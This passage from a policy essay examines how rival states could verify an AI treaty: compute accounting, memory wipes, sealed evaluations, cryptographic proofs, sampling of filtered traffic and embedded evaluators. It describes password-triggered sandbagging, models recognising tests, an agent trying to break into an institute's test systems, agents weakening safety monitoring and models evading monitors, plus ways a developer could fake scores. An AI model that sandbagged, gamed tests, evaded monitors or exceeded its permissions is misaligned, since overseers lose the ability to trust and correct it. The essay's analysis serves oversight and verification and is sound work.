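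Scher and Thiergart think small changes to existing technology would be enough and that inspectors would not have to see any of Tarn's code. But they list advances in distributed training, which let chips work together with less communication, among the main difficulties for verification. Most of the mechanisms they surveyed would need years of research and development.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes three thresholds, any one of which would probably make training impractical with current algorithms:

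- The Verifier can account for more than 95% of the computation or memory in use.
- The operator wipes the machines' memory every few minutes.
- Replays of outputs are so exact that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry hidden data.

When the essay first appeared, its writer knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds. The writer later became more hopeful and expected prototypes that met some of them within a few months. The first threshold allows a 5% gap, the same as in the calculation for Tarn's data centre. That may be good enough for slowing frontier training, but a treaty that forbade every undeclared run above 10²⁵ FLOP would need a smaller gap.

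A memory wipe would delete any undeclared model or half-finished training, and the operator could then reload only declared weights. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* (2026) explains how a Verifier can confirm a wipe on hardware it doesn't trust. The Verifier sends a random seed, which the machine uses to fill its memory with a long chain of values, each calculated from earlier ones. The Verifier then asks for the values at random places and allows about a millisecond for each reply. In Amodo's design for main memory, the machine could do about 41,000 calculations in that time, but would need more than 65,000 to recreate a missing value. A correct reply therefore shows that the value was in memory, in space that could otherwise have held something else.

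Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, tested the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and measured its speed on a server with H200 chips. From these results it estimates that wiping one tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes without the disks and more than 24 hours with them. Both are too slow for a wipe every few minutes. Wiping in parallel might shorten the time, and a data centre could keep its disks apart from its chips. All the parts also have to be wiped together, or the operator could move data from one to another.

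### The first hardware pilots

Two companies began assembling these parts into working systems in 2026. Amodo Design's announcement, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, describes a pilot that combines network taps with the DiFR check on a rack of H200s, but gives no results. Amodo also has separate projects on power analysis, tap design and memory wipes, and it hosted the H200s used by Kimpson and by Gargiulo and Kulp.

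The other company, a startup called Lucid Computing, is building a testbed inside a government-funded research institute in Europe. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the plan, which begins with two servers of eight H100s each. The servers will carry on with their normal work while the verification equipment tries to confirm claims about where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. The operator signs a list of jobs, and a device in the cluster compares the list with power readings, network records and the chips' own attestations.

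The institute's security team will test Lucid's work, planning the attacks without showing Lucid the plan in advance. Both sides have to agree on rules for publication before testing begins, so that failures are published too. The project runs for 18 months and has no results yet. Lucid says that the system is not ready for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to extend it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

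The field's biggest gap is the lack of attacks of this kind. Lucid Computing cites a progress report in which Amodo found that the algorithms for replaying work had advanced well, but that the security of the replay computers, the checks on tap installation and the physical protection of sites were behind schedule. Organised attempts to defeat a replay system had not started. Lucid also offers researchers free use of a data centre space in Sunnyvale, California, although its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* lists only one cabinet there and does not guarantee any AI chips.

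Lucid aims to estimate the amount of computing from power readings to within 10%. A 10% error would leave about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP unexplained if Lucid's 16 chips ran for 90 days at 40% of full speed, which is too little for any run that the proposed treaties cover. The same error at Tarn's data centre would leave 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP unexplained, about three times the EU threshold.

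## Whether the reported tests were run on the real system

Even if the rival could account for all of Tarn's computing, it would not know whether Tarn's models are safe to use. Its only evidence is one line in the inventory, where Tarn reports that its public assistant passed the agreed virology test by answering 14% of the questions correctly, below the 20% limit. Saying that the assistant passed combines three claims, any of which can be false even if the other two are true.

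Identity is the claim that the tested system is the one in use. It is false if Tarn tests a version it trained to refuse virology questions but sells customers a different version. Execution is the claim that the agreed test ran in full and that Tarn reported the result honestly. Validity is the claim that the result reflects what the system can do, or would do, outside the test.

Tarn could cheat without making up any numbers, by running a test several times and reporting only the lowest score. Suppose each test draws 200 questions at random from a large pool, and the assistant passes if it gets fewer than 20% right. If it would get 23% of the whole pool right, it should fail, but by luck it would still pass about 14% of the time. With five attempts, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 52%. Selective reporting already happens where high scores are good for business. *Double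 Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which one leading laboratory tried 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard and published the best.

### A sealed test from start to finish

An attested program that runs secret test questions on a model with secret weights can confirm which model was tested and that the test was run, but only for the time of the test. A treaty also has to cover what happens before and after. The protocol below extends a design that Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built and tried on a small model in *Attestable Audits* (2025).

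1. Tarn commits to the system. It enters in the inventory the hashes of the assistant's weights, its filter, its standing instructions and the tools it can use. The weights alone would not be enough, because the same weights can do more with a web browser.
2. The rival commits to the test. It gives Tarn one hash that covers the questions, the marking program, the pass mark, the number of attempts and a long random number. Without the random number, Tarn could guess at the contents and check its guesses against the hash. From now on Tarn cannot retrain the model to suit the questions, and the rival cannot pick questions to suit the model.
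3. The protected machine compares both sides' material with the hashes and runs the test. The model and the test code run in a closed-off area inside the machine, so that a malicious test cannot alter the program that signs the result.
4. The machine signs a statement that links the hashes to a single overall score. It publishes the statement in a log that accepts new entries but allows no deletions.
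5. When Tarn later offers the assistant to customers, protected machines load the weights, look up the signed result and refuse to start if the hashes differ. Each answer carries a signature that links it to the model, the question and the test score.

The log has to record when each run starts as well as how it ends. In the design of Trask and colleagues, the only privilege of the party hosting the protected machine is to turn it off. Tarn could use that privilege to stop a run that was going badly and try again, so the treaty would need to limit interrupted runs.

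The last step works only if the chips that serve customers have the protective features. Where they don't, the Verifier can take random samples of real answers and check them against the tested weights with the replay method from the previous section. The samples must also include answers to questions that Tarn's router sends to the small model, or most of the product would go unchecked.

Schnabl and colleagues add an optional step for models that are too big for the protected machine. The machine compresses the model and signs a statement that the small file came from the large one, and the audit of the small file then counts as an approximate audit of both. In their results, a compressed copy of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, got 51.4% on a general-knowledge exam called MMLU, while the uncompressed model got 58.9%. With a gap of that size on a test for dangerous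 capabilities, the compressed copy could pass when the full model would fail, so a treaty should require tests on the version that customers get.

### What the pilots protected

The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tried out a confidential evaluation in 2024 with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, the partners used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions. Anthropic and the institute each supplied a fake version of their material so that a researcher could write the test program without seeing the original. Both organisations read and approved the program, which ran on an H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud.

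The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run, which would presumably take two rival governments much longer.

OpenMined itself says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 pilot fell short of the real goal because neither side had an actual secret at stake. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a second pilot on 27 August 2026 in which both sides did. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, put private prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. AVERI's prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks,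 self-harm and violent crime, and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The prompts were hidden from Google and the weights from the testers. Trask and colleagues report no scores.

Code can be as secret as data, and their design allows for this. Each side is supposed to read the other's program before approving it, but Google may not want to show how its model runs, and AVERI may not want to show how it marks answers. Either side can therefore black out passages, provided the machine confirms that the hidden code calls only approved functions. These are operations like adding two arrays of numbers, which reveal no trade secrets and cannot send data out.

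In the pilot this worked only in part. Google's software relied on too many internal functions for the project to replace, so nobody could inspect or restrict all of the code. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, on a machine in Google's cloud. This kind of protection assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker will not collude against the user, and here the cloud company owned the model under test. A rival government could hardly accept that arrangement, though a nonprofit working with a partner reasonably can.

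The Google pilot was also limited in size. It used one H100, whereas each copy of Tarn's assistant takes 32 H100-equivalents. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many protected chips as the next milestone.

Cost is hardly an obstacle to running a test on protected machines. The ones Schnabl and colleagues used had no AI chips, so they had to run their model on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected AI chip. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, so a test of 200 questions with 2,000 tokens each would cost about $23. With protected AI chips, they expect the overhead to fall to perhaps five times, and Trask and colleagues cite an NVIDIA figure of less than 5% for the H100.

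### Proofs that need no trusted chip

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues proposed using a zero-knowledge proof instead of a trusted chip, so that nobody would have to trust NVIDIA or Huawei. Tarn would commit to its weights, run the test, and attach a proof that those weights produced the answers.

To build such a proof, the prover first writes every step of the model's computation as an equation between whole numbers. Checking the equations one by one would take as long as running the model, so the proof system combines them into claims about very large sums. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the main tool, sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds, so a billion terms need about 30. In each round the verifier picks a random number, and the prover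 replies with a low-degree polynomial that has to fit its earlier replies. A prover who lies about the sum has to send a false polynomial in some round. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random point almost certainly exposes the lie.

The earlier figure of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer is roughly the time needed to prove each token separately, at the 803 seconds that Xia and colleagues report for one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Newer systems can prove a whole answer at once. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on a single chip. It also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that handles a version of Llama 4 with 400 billion weights. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a competing method, gives FlashProve's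 time for a single token. The systems ran on different chips, so the times in the table are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Largest model shown | Cost of running or proving | Are the weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | 58.8 seconds for one new token after a 1,024-token prompt | Yes |
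| Protected chip (2026) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size unpublished | Less than 5% slower, by NVIDIA's figure | Yes, if the chip is sound |

By Sable's figures, a test of 200 questions with 4,096 tokens each would take about five hours on one chip and cost about $13. If time and cost grew in proportion to the number of weights, the same test on Tarn's trillion-weight assistant would take one chip about a week and cost $400. A government could pay that for every frontier model in the world. Proofs are much closer to being practical for tests and spot checks than for every answer to every customer, because a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the answer.

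They don't keep the test questions secret from Tarn, though, because Tarn has to run the computation itself. The method of South and colleagues certifies results on public inputs. The rival could withhold its questions until Tarn had committed to a set of weights, but it could then use each question for only one test.

A proof also covers a slightly different model from the original. Ordinary AI chips round their results in ways that an exact proof can't account for, so Solberg converts the model to whole numbers. The converted model's top-ranked next token matches the original's in 86.3% of positions. For the proof to cover the same model that Tarn sells, Tarn would have to sell the converted one.

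Solberg points out that FlashProve accepts a reply that has been cut short as if it were complete. Tarn could therefore lower its score on a virology test by cutting off each answer just before the crucial step. Sable does prove where an answer should end, but each proof leaks a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs, or 95 tests of 200 questions, would reveal them all. Long tasks are harder still, since Sable takes 398 seconds to prove 16,384 tokens, more than four times as long as for 4,096. An agent that works for a day may produce millions of tokens, and the proof doesn't cover the web pages and programs it uses.

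*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster check, which opens only the values along one path through the network. It takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM on the same model. But it gives less certainty than a proof of every step, and each check reveals some of the weights to the other side.

The best arrangement for rival states may be to generate the proof inside the sealed room. The room would keep the test questions secret from Tarn, and the proof would prevent anyone from using a rigged chip to forge the score.

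### When a genuine score misleads

Even if these checks work and everyone accepts that Tarn's assistant scored 14%, the score can still be a poor guide to whether the assistant would give novices dangerous help, which the treaty exists to prevent.

One reason is weak elicitation. Eliciting an ability means drawing it out with better prompts, worked examples, tools or more attempts. The compressed Llama model that scored 51.4% on MMLU would have scored 57.4% if Schnabl and colleagues had left out the answers their program could not read. The uncompressed model scored 58.9% in their test and 66.7% in Meta's own, where the prompt contained five worked examples. All four figures were obtained honestly, and they differ by up to 15 points. If the reported score for Tarn's assistant were also 15 points too low, its real score would be 29%.

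Repeated attempts also matter, because a model with a 14% chance of getting a question right has a 78% chance of getting it right at least once in ten independent tries. A hacker who can see whether an attack worked benefits fully from this, but a would-be poisoner benefits much less because they may not be able to tell a right protocol from a wrong one.

A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that UK AISI found in December 2025 that models can do this when a prompt tells them to, but saw no evidence that they do it spontaneously. That is little comfort to a treaty partner, because a developer can train a model to sandbag. Tarn could train the assistant to give wrong answers about viruses unless the question contains a certain password,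 and give the password to a ministry. The hashes would match, the test would run in full, and the signed score would be the one the model got, but it would understate what the model can do for anyone with the password.

Testers have trouble detecting models that hide their abilities. UK AISI tried ten detection methods in an exercise in which one team trained models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team had to identify which ones did. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that the second team could not reliably tell them apart. Prompts failed to bring out the hidden ability, but further training succeeded, even with a single correct demonstration. The training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding an ability. That may be less of a problem for a treaty. If a little training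 makes a model dangerous, the other side would want to know either way, because anyone who steals the weights can do the same training.

A model that knows it is being tested can behave well just for the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the real test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. More recent agents can also find out a lot about their surroundings. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

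A model can also cheat to get a higher score. UK AISI describes a hacking test that nobody could solve because staff had set it up wrongly. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems, and set off a security alarm. The institute treats its counts of such attempts as minimums, since its monitor may miss some.

Sealed questions don't keep Tarn's model from recognizing a test, because they hide the test only from Tarn's staff. The protected machine may even make the test easier to recognize, since a model with no internet connection that gets 200 virology questions in a row has a strong hint that it is being tested. Inspectors could mix their questions into real customer traffic, but then they would need access to the live service, and Tarn might spot the questions.

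Testers have often relied on a model's written reasoning to notice that it suspects a test or plans to fail one, but this reasoning is becoming a less reliable source. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning shows. When the institute told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, they also evaded a monitor more often if it saw only their actions and not their reasoning. The institute says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. It had earlier asked 25 experts about the future of audits and monitoring for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026).

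### Why better proof does not make a better test

A proof of execution establishes that a specific set of weights produced the reported score on a specific set of questions. The parties to the treaty need to know how the model would behave when people who want something from it ask other questions. Even if the score is certain, how well it predicts this behavior depends entirely on the quality of the test.

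Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that Tarn's assistant is dangerous. The test exposes a dangerous model 60% of the time and never fails a safe one, and Tarn can fake a pass for 10% of failures. After a reported pass, the chance that the assistant is dangerous is still about 32%. Perfect proof that the reported test was run on the real assistant would lower it only to 29%. A better test that exposes 90% of dangerous models would lower it to 16%, even if Tarn could still fake passes at the same rate.

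Without any check on execution, Tarn could fake every pass, and even the best test would leave the chance at 50%. A regime therefore needs a decent check on execution first, after which more effort should go into the tests. However, the engineering appears to be going better on execution checks than on tests. Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions of secure evaluation to be available soon, but warned that many important properties of AI systems might remain impossible to verify even if the security problems were solved. MIRI's *Summary* of their work finds that, as of 2026, AI abilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, and adds that an agreement to slow down might let evaluators catch up.

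Protected machines could help with validity if they ran more than a list of questions. Trask and colleagues note that some evaluators need the weights themselves, for instance to read a model's internal activity or to steer it. Inside the sealed room, the rival's program could do this to Tarn's assistant, or train a copy to bring out hidden skills and then delete the copy. Tarn would want to examine that program very closely, because it would be letting a much more complicated foreign program work on its weights.

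### Who chooses the questions

So far the rival has written the questions, so it could cheat. If it fills the test with questions from a school textbook, any model will get more than a fifth right, and Tarn will have to withdraw a harmless product without knowing why. The parties could guard against this by giving the same sealed test to an old public model that both consider harmless. If that model also gets more than a fifth right, the test is too easy. They could also give the test to the rival's own best model, or have each side write half of the questions.

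Governments have some practice in testing AI together, though not across this divide. Public AI institutes from several countries formed a network in November 2024, now called the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. China was not among the ten founding members. In their first joint exercise, members tested Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages, mainly to learn where their methods differed. A second exercise used more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages on two open models. Both the models' safeguards and the AI models used to grade the responses were more reliable in some languages than in others. A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents on tasks involving leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. Members focused on how to run such tests, because an agent's result depends on its tools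 and settings as well as on the model.

These differences can lead to false accusations under a treaty. If Tarn reports 14% and the rival gets 29% from the same weights, the cause could be fraud or five worked examples in the prompt. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government in a series by the network's members, asks evaluators to report enough for others to understand and trust a result. A treaty would also have to fix the prompts, languages, tools, number of attempts and marking rules in advance. The rival could include them all in its commitment. It would be sensible to test in both English and Chinese, since a filter that works in one may fail in the other.

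Two states can compare results only if they measure the same thing, which is a reason to share tests. An unwelcome result is also harder to dismiss if both states helped design the test. But a good set of virology questions with model answers also teaches virology, and a good hacking test contains working attacks. A government that shares such a test may teach its rival something and also reveal what it believes is possible.

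Developers could also train their models on shared test questions. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. Isaac and colleagues compare such a model to a student who has seen the exam in advance, and whose perfect score means nothing. In a test for dangerous skills, a developer would be tempted to lower the score instead. Tarn would gain by training its assistant to answer the test questions wrong while keeping the underlying knowledge.

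The sensible compromise is for governments to openly share what they measure, how they prompt the model and how they score its answers, along with a few harmless sample questions, but to send the dangerous questions only to the protected machine. Outside biologists could not then point out bad questions, so the parties would need a few vetted experts to review them.

Secrecy also determines how long test questions remain usable. If Tarn reads every question as it runs the test, as it would with a proof outside the sealed room, ten tests use up a pool of 2,000 questions. The rival can reuse the same questions for years if a machine keeps them secret, but this gives Tarn even more reason to break into the machine.

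## Whether the promised mitigations are in force

Tarn's assistant got 14% of the virology questions right with its filters on and 58% with them off. The limit is 20%, so it passes only with the filters on. Even if the May test was sound, the rival has to know whether the same filters are running for customers in August.

### Where mitigations leave evidence

Tarn's inventory entry for the assistant lists training to refuse dangerous requests, version 3 of the filter, and a rule that two employees must approve any copying of the weights. The training changed the weights. The filter is part of the serving software, the programs that carry requests to the model and answers back to users. The copying rule exists only in what Tarn's employees do. Where a mitigation is implemented determines what an inspector can measure and how long the result stays true.

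| Where the evidence is | Examples | What an inspector could measure | When the finding goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safety training; dangerous texts left out of the training data | Refusals in a sealed test with filters off; searches of the training data | When Tarn changes the weights, and with them the hash |
| Serving software | Input and output filters; monitoring; access limits | Hash of the running software; random samples of requests; test accounts | At any update or change of settings, possibly within minutes |
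| Organisation | Security of the weights; staged release; incident response | Access logs, attempted break-ins, drills, interviews | When staff, routines or budgets change, often without a trace |

Findings about a model's weights stay valid longest. If a model refuses 95% of a set of dangerous requests in May, a model with identical weights will refuse about the same share in August, and inspectors can compare hashes to confirm that the weights are identical. Inspectors could check a promise to leave dangerous papers out of the training data by searching that data in the sealed room, once replays have confirmed that the finished weights were trained on it. They would still need to test the model, because it may piece together the missing knowledge from other texts. However, someone who steals the weights can undo these mitigations fairly cheaply, since a little further training may be enough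 to remove a model's refusals.

Serving software includes more than the filter. Albert Ziegler's team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models. He says that judging a whole system may require access to its instructions, tools, permissions, security controls and logs, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. Somebody at Tarn could alter any of these in minutes without changing the weights. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News. These cases are a reason to check serving software continuously.

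Organisational promises are the hardest to measure. Inspectors can compare Tarn's log of approved copies with the copies they find, but this misses any unlogged copy that stays hidden. They could test incident response by having a few managers stage a theft and timing how long the security team takes to notice. The result is valid only until the people on that team leave. Staged release is easier to check because account records show when Tarn gave each group of customers access, and a finding about a past date does not expire. Physical limits are also easier, since inspectors can measure directly whether Tarn has slowed its outgoing lines enough to hinder a theft of the weights.

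Companies have already promised much of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared the published policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve promise safeguards on deployed models, eleven promise to secure the weights, and nine set conditions for halting a release. Each company chose its own wording, so a treaty would first have to turn the promises into measurable requirements.

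### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two products that use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, which *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) gives as the reason the company can offer it to all users. Mythos does not have those safeguards (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*), and organisations have to apply for it through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

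If both products load the same file, its hash is the same for both, so an inspector could not tell from the hash whether a serving machine would help a stranger break into a power grid. Each product would need its own inventory entry, with the hash of its serving software and a rule about who may use the product.

The way a safeguard works can also provide evidence that it is in force. In the earlier Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June, a weaker model called Claude Opus 4.8 answered requests on some sensitive topics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that less than 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards on average. Inspectors could replay sampled answers to flagged requests to check that they came from Opus's weights. They could also count how many sessions in a random sample triggered the safeguards. If the true share were 4%, a sample of 300 would include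 about 12, and the chance of finding none would be about one in 200,000. This count would reveal a filter that had been switched off, but not one that had been slightly weakened.

An important mitigation for Mythos is limiting access to approved customers. Inspectors could check that every sampled request came from an approved account, then visit a few of the approved organisations to see whether they do the work they described. A rival government such as China's might still object to who is approved. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. This vetting helps protect China from criminals who want to use the model, but not from an American agency that passes the vetting.

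Inspectors' findings about Fable would soon have been out of date. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, withdrew it after government directives, and by 1 July was restoring it with more safeguards, as Crosman (2026) reported in *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger*. By November the company had moved on to version 5.1 and then 5.2.

### What 300 samples can find

Suppose 1% of requests to Tarn's assistant bypass the filter. As with the doctored chips, a random sample of 300 then has about a 95% chance of including at least one, because the chance that all 300 went through the filter is

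0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

It makes almost no difference whether the assistant handles a hundred thousand requests a day or ten million. If customers use it evenly around the clock, a daily sample of this size would have the same chance of catching Tarn if it switched the filter off for about 15 minutes a day.

Detecting a rarer bypass takes a larger sample, roughly three divided by the bypass rate. A rate of 0.1% takes 3,000 requests, and if Tarn exempts a ministry that sends one request in 100,000, detecting that takes 300,000. Sampling by account would take fewer requests in the ministry's case. If Tarn has 10,000 accounts, checking one request from each is enough to expose an account that always skips the filter.

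The parties could use network taps to collect the sample. The Verifier would pick its 300 requests only after the taps had hashed the traffic, so Tarn could not switch the filter on for those requests alone. A harmless request usually gets the same answer with or without a filter, so the answers alone would not reveal most bypasses. The filter would therefore have to sign a record of each request it handled, and a request without a validly signed record would count as a bypass.

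The 95% holds only if the inspectors sample from all traffic. If Tarn gives them a list of requests that leaves out the ministry's, 300 clean samples are evidence only about the other customers. This is the completeness problem again, since no record can show that there were no other requests.

Taps on the data centre's outside lines would catch requests that Tarn left off its list, but not those from researchers working inside the building. Tarn could also run an extra copy of the model without the filter. One copy takes 32 H100-equivalents, or 0.03% of the data centre's capacity, so compute accounting that is accurate to 5% could miss about 156 such copies. A search for clusters of thousands of chips would also miss a copy running outside the data centre. Sampling can show that the filter covers the service Tarn declared. To find out whether the same weights also run without a filter, inspectors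 need a way to tie chips to listed weights and some assurance that nobody has carried a copy out of the building.

### When a mitigation is present but doesn't work

A filter can check every request and still let dangerous answers through. Suppose Tarn's filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who rewords a request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one version past it. If Tarn closes an account after five blocked requests, the chance drops to about 5%, unless the attacker can open another account. Inspectors therefore have to test the filter, the account ban and the identity checks together.

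Baker and colleagues give an example of a rule that avoids arguments over which measures count. If tests indicate an unmanageable risk, the developer must address it before large-scale deployment, and further tests determine whether the developer has succeeded. Under such a rule, Tarn can choose its own mitigations, but the rule's effectiveness depends on how hard the testers try to get around them.

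In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming (deliberately attacking) part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had also found new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. Both companies would have passed a check that only confirmed monitoring was in place.

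A rival state can confirm a successful attack by running it again in the sealed room. An unsuccessful campaign is much weaker evidence, because the attackers may have lacked skill or persistence, and Tarn could hire poor ones. The rival could measure their skill by asking a neutral engineer to plant ten known flaws in a copy of the filter. If the attackers find only four, they have probably missed many of the real flaws too. The rival could also send its own attackers, but that would show it how to get past Tarn's safeguards, and it would have to reveal its best techniques, which it might prefer to save for real use.

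Nobody can test every mitigation against every danger, so developers also write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Anthropic's risk reports serve a similar purpose, and METR has reviewed several. For its review of a pilot report in 2025, METR had access to internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

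In May 2026 METR reviewed a later report's section on the risks of AI speeding up AI research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey it cited had problems with its sample size, questions and framing. The risk could still have been as low as Anthropic thought.

A rival could break a safety case into steps in the same way and sort them by how well it can check each one. It could test claims about the model in the sealed room and ask to read internal documents on site, but it would have little reason to believe a survey of the developer's own staff. If the safety case's conclusion depends on that survey, even perfect proof of every other step would not be enough to verify the conclusion.

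### Outside evaluators inside a company

METR's reviews of risk reports come months apart, while the software that serves a model can change every day. In September, Amodei promised to embed evaluators at Anthropic who would be there all the time. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend) in training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

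The arrangement began within weeks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive access like that of employees. Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

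*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose how far its findings depended on redacted material, but a foreign government would have to take much of the reasoning on METR's word. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers, which is also the information a rival state would most want.

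Bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or change its management, and in extreme cases can close it. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking regulation expert at the University of Wyoming, objects that Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report, according to 凤凰网科技. This limit matters less for a treaty than for domestic regulation, because treaty inspectors only need to see and report, and governments decide how to respond. Hill's other criticism applies fully to a treaty. She argues that evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the company picks them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions.

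SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many personal ties to the industry, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. A rival government would have good reason to ask for an evaluator that Anthropic did not choose, though none of this shows that METR's findings are wrong.

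Anthropic's own legislative proposal would address part of this criticism. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that frontier developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that the evaluator could have no financial ties to the developer, and that a rating and assignment system would stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator.

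Legal powers do not guarantee firm supervision either. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, renewed its criticism of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a main US bank regulator. The FDIC does not require the case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate, which raises the risk that they grow too close to the banks, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. The FDIC and another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), have since narrowed their use of warnings and enforcement actions, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*.

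Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and companies cannot withdraw from them as they could from a voluntary arrangement with evaluators. But a yearly audit is better suited to checking model weights and organisational routines than the software that serves the models. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, and a yearly auditor might have examined only one of them. A treaty would need checks that are legally required, like the Illinois audits, and evaluators who are constantly present, like those at Anthropic. It would also need people able to do the work, and *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, concludes that even California still has to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system.

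### Could a foreign inspector do this job?

A Chinese official stationed at Anthropic, or an American one at a Chinese laboratory, would see training methods as well as safeguards. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, such access could expose so many secrets that no level of inspection would keep both states in the agreement. Neither government is likely to accept such an arrangement.

Much of the job requires less than this. Foreign inspectors could watch drills, measure the outgoing lines, compare approval logs with the copies they find, and choose which requests are examined in the sealed room. They could review sensitive documents on site, as bank examiners sometimes do. In July 2026, US bank regulators said they would restrict how highly sensitive examination information is sent and stored, and would use alternatives such as on-site reviews (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive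 exam data*). An inspector who reads a document on site still remembers it, so the parties would have to decide which documents are worth that risk.

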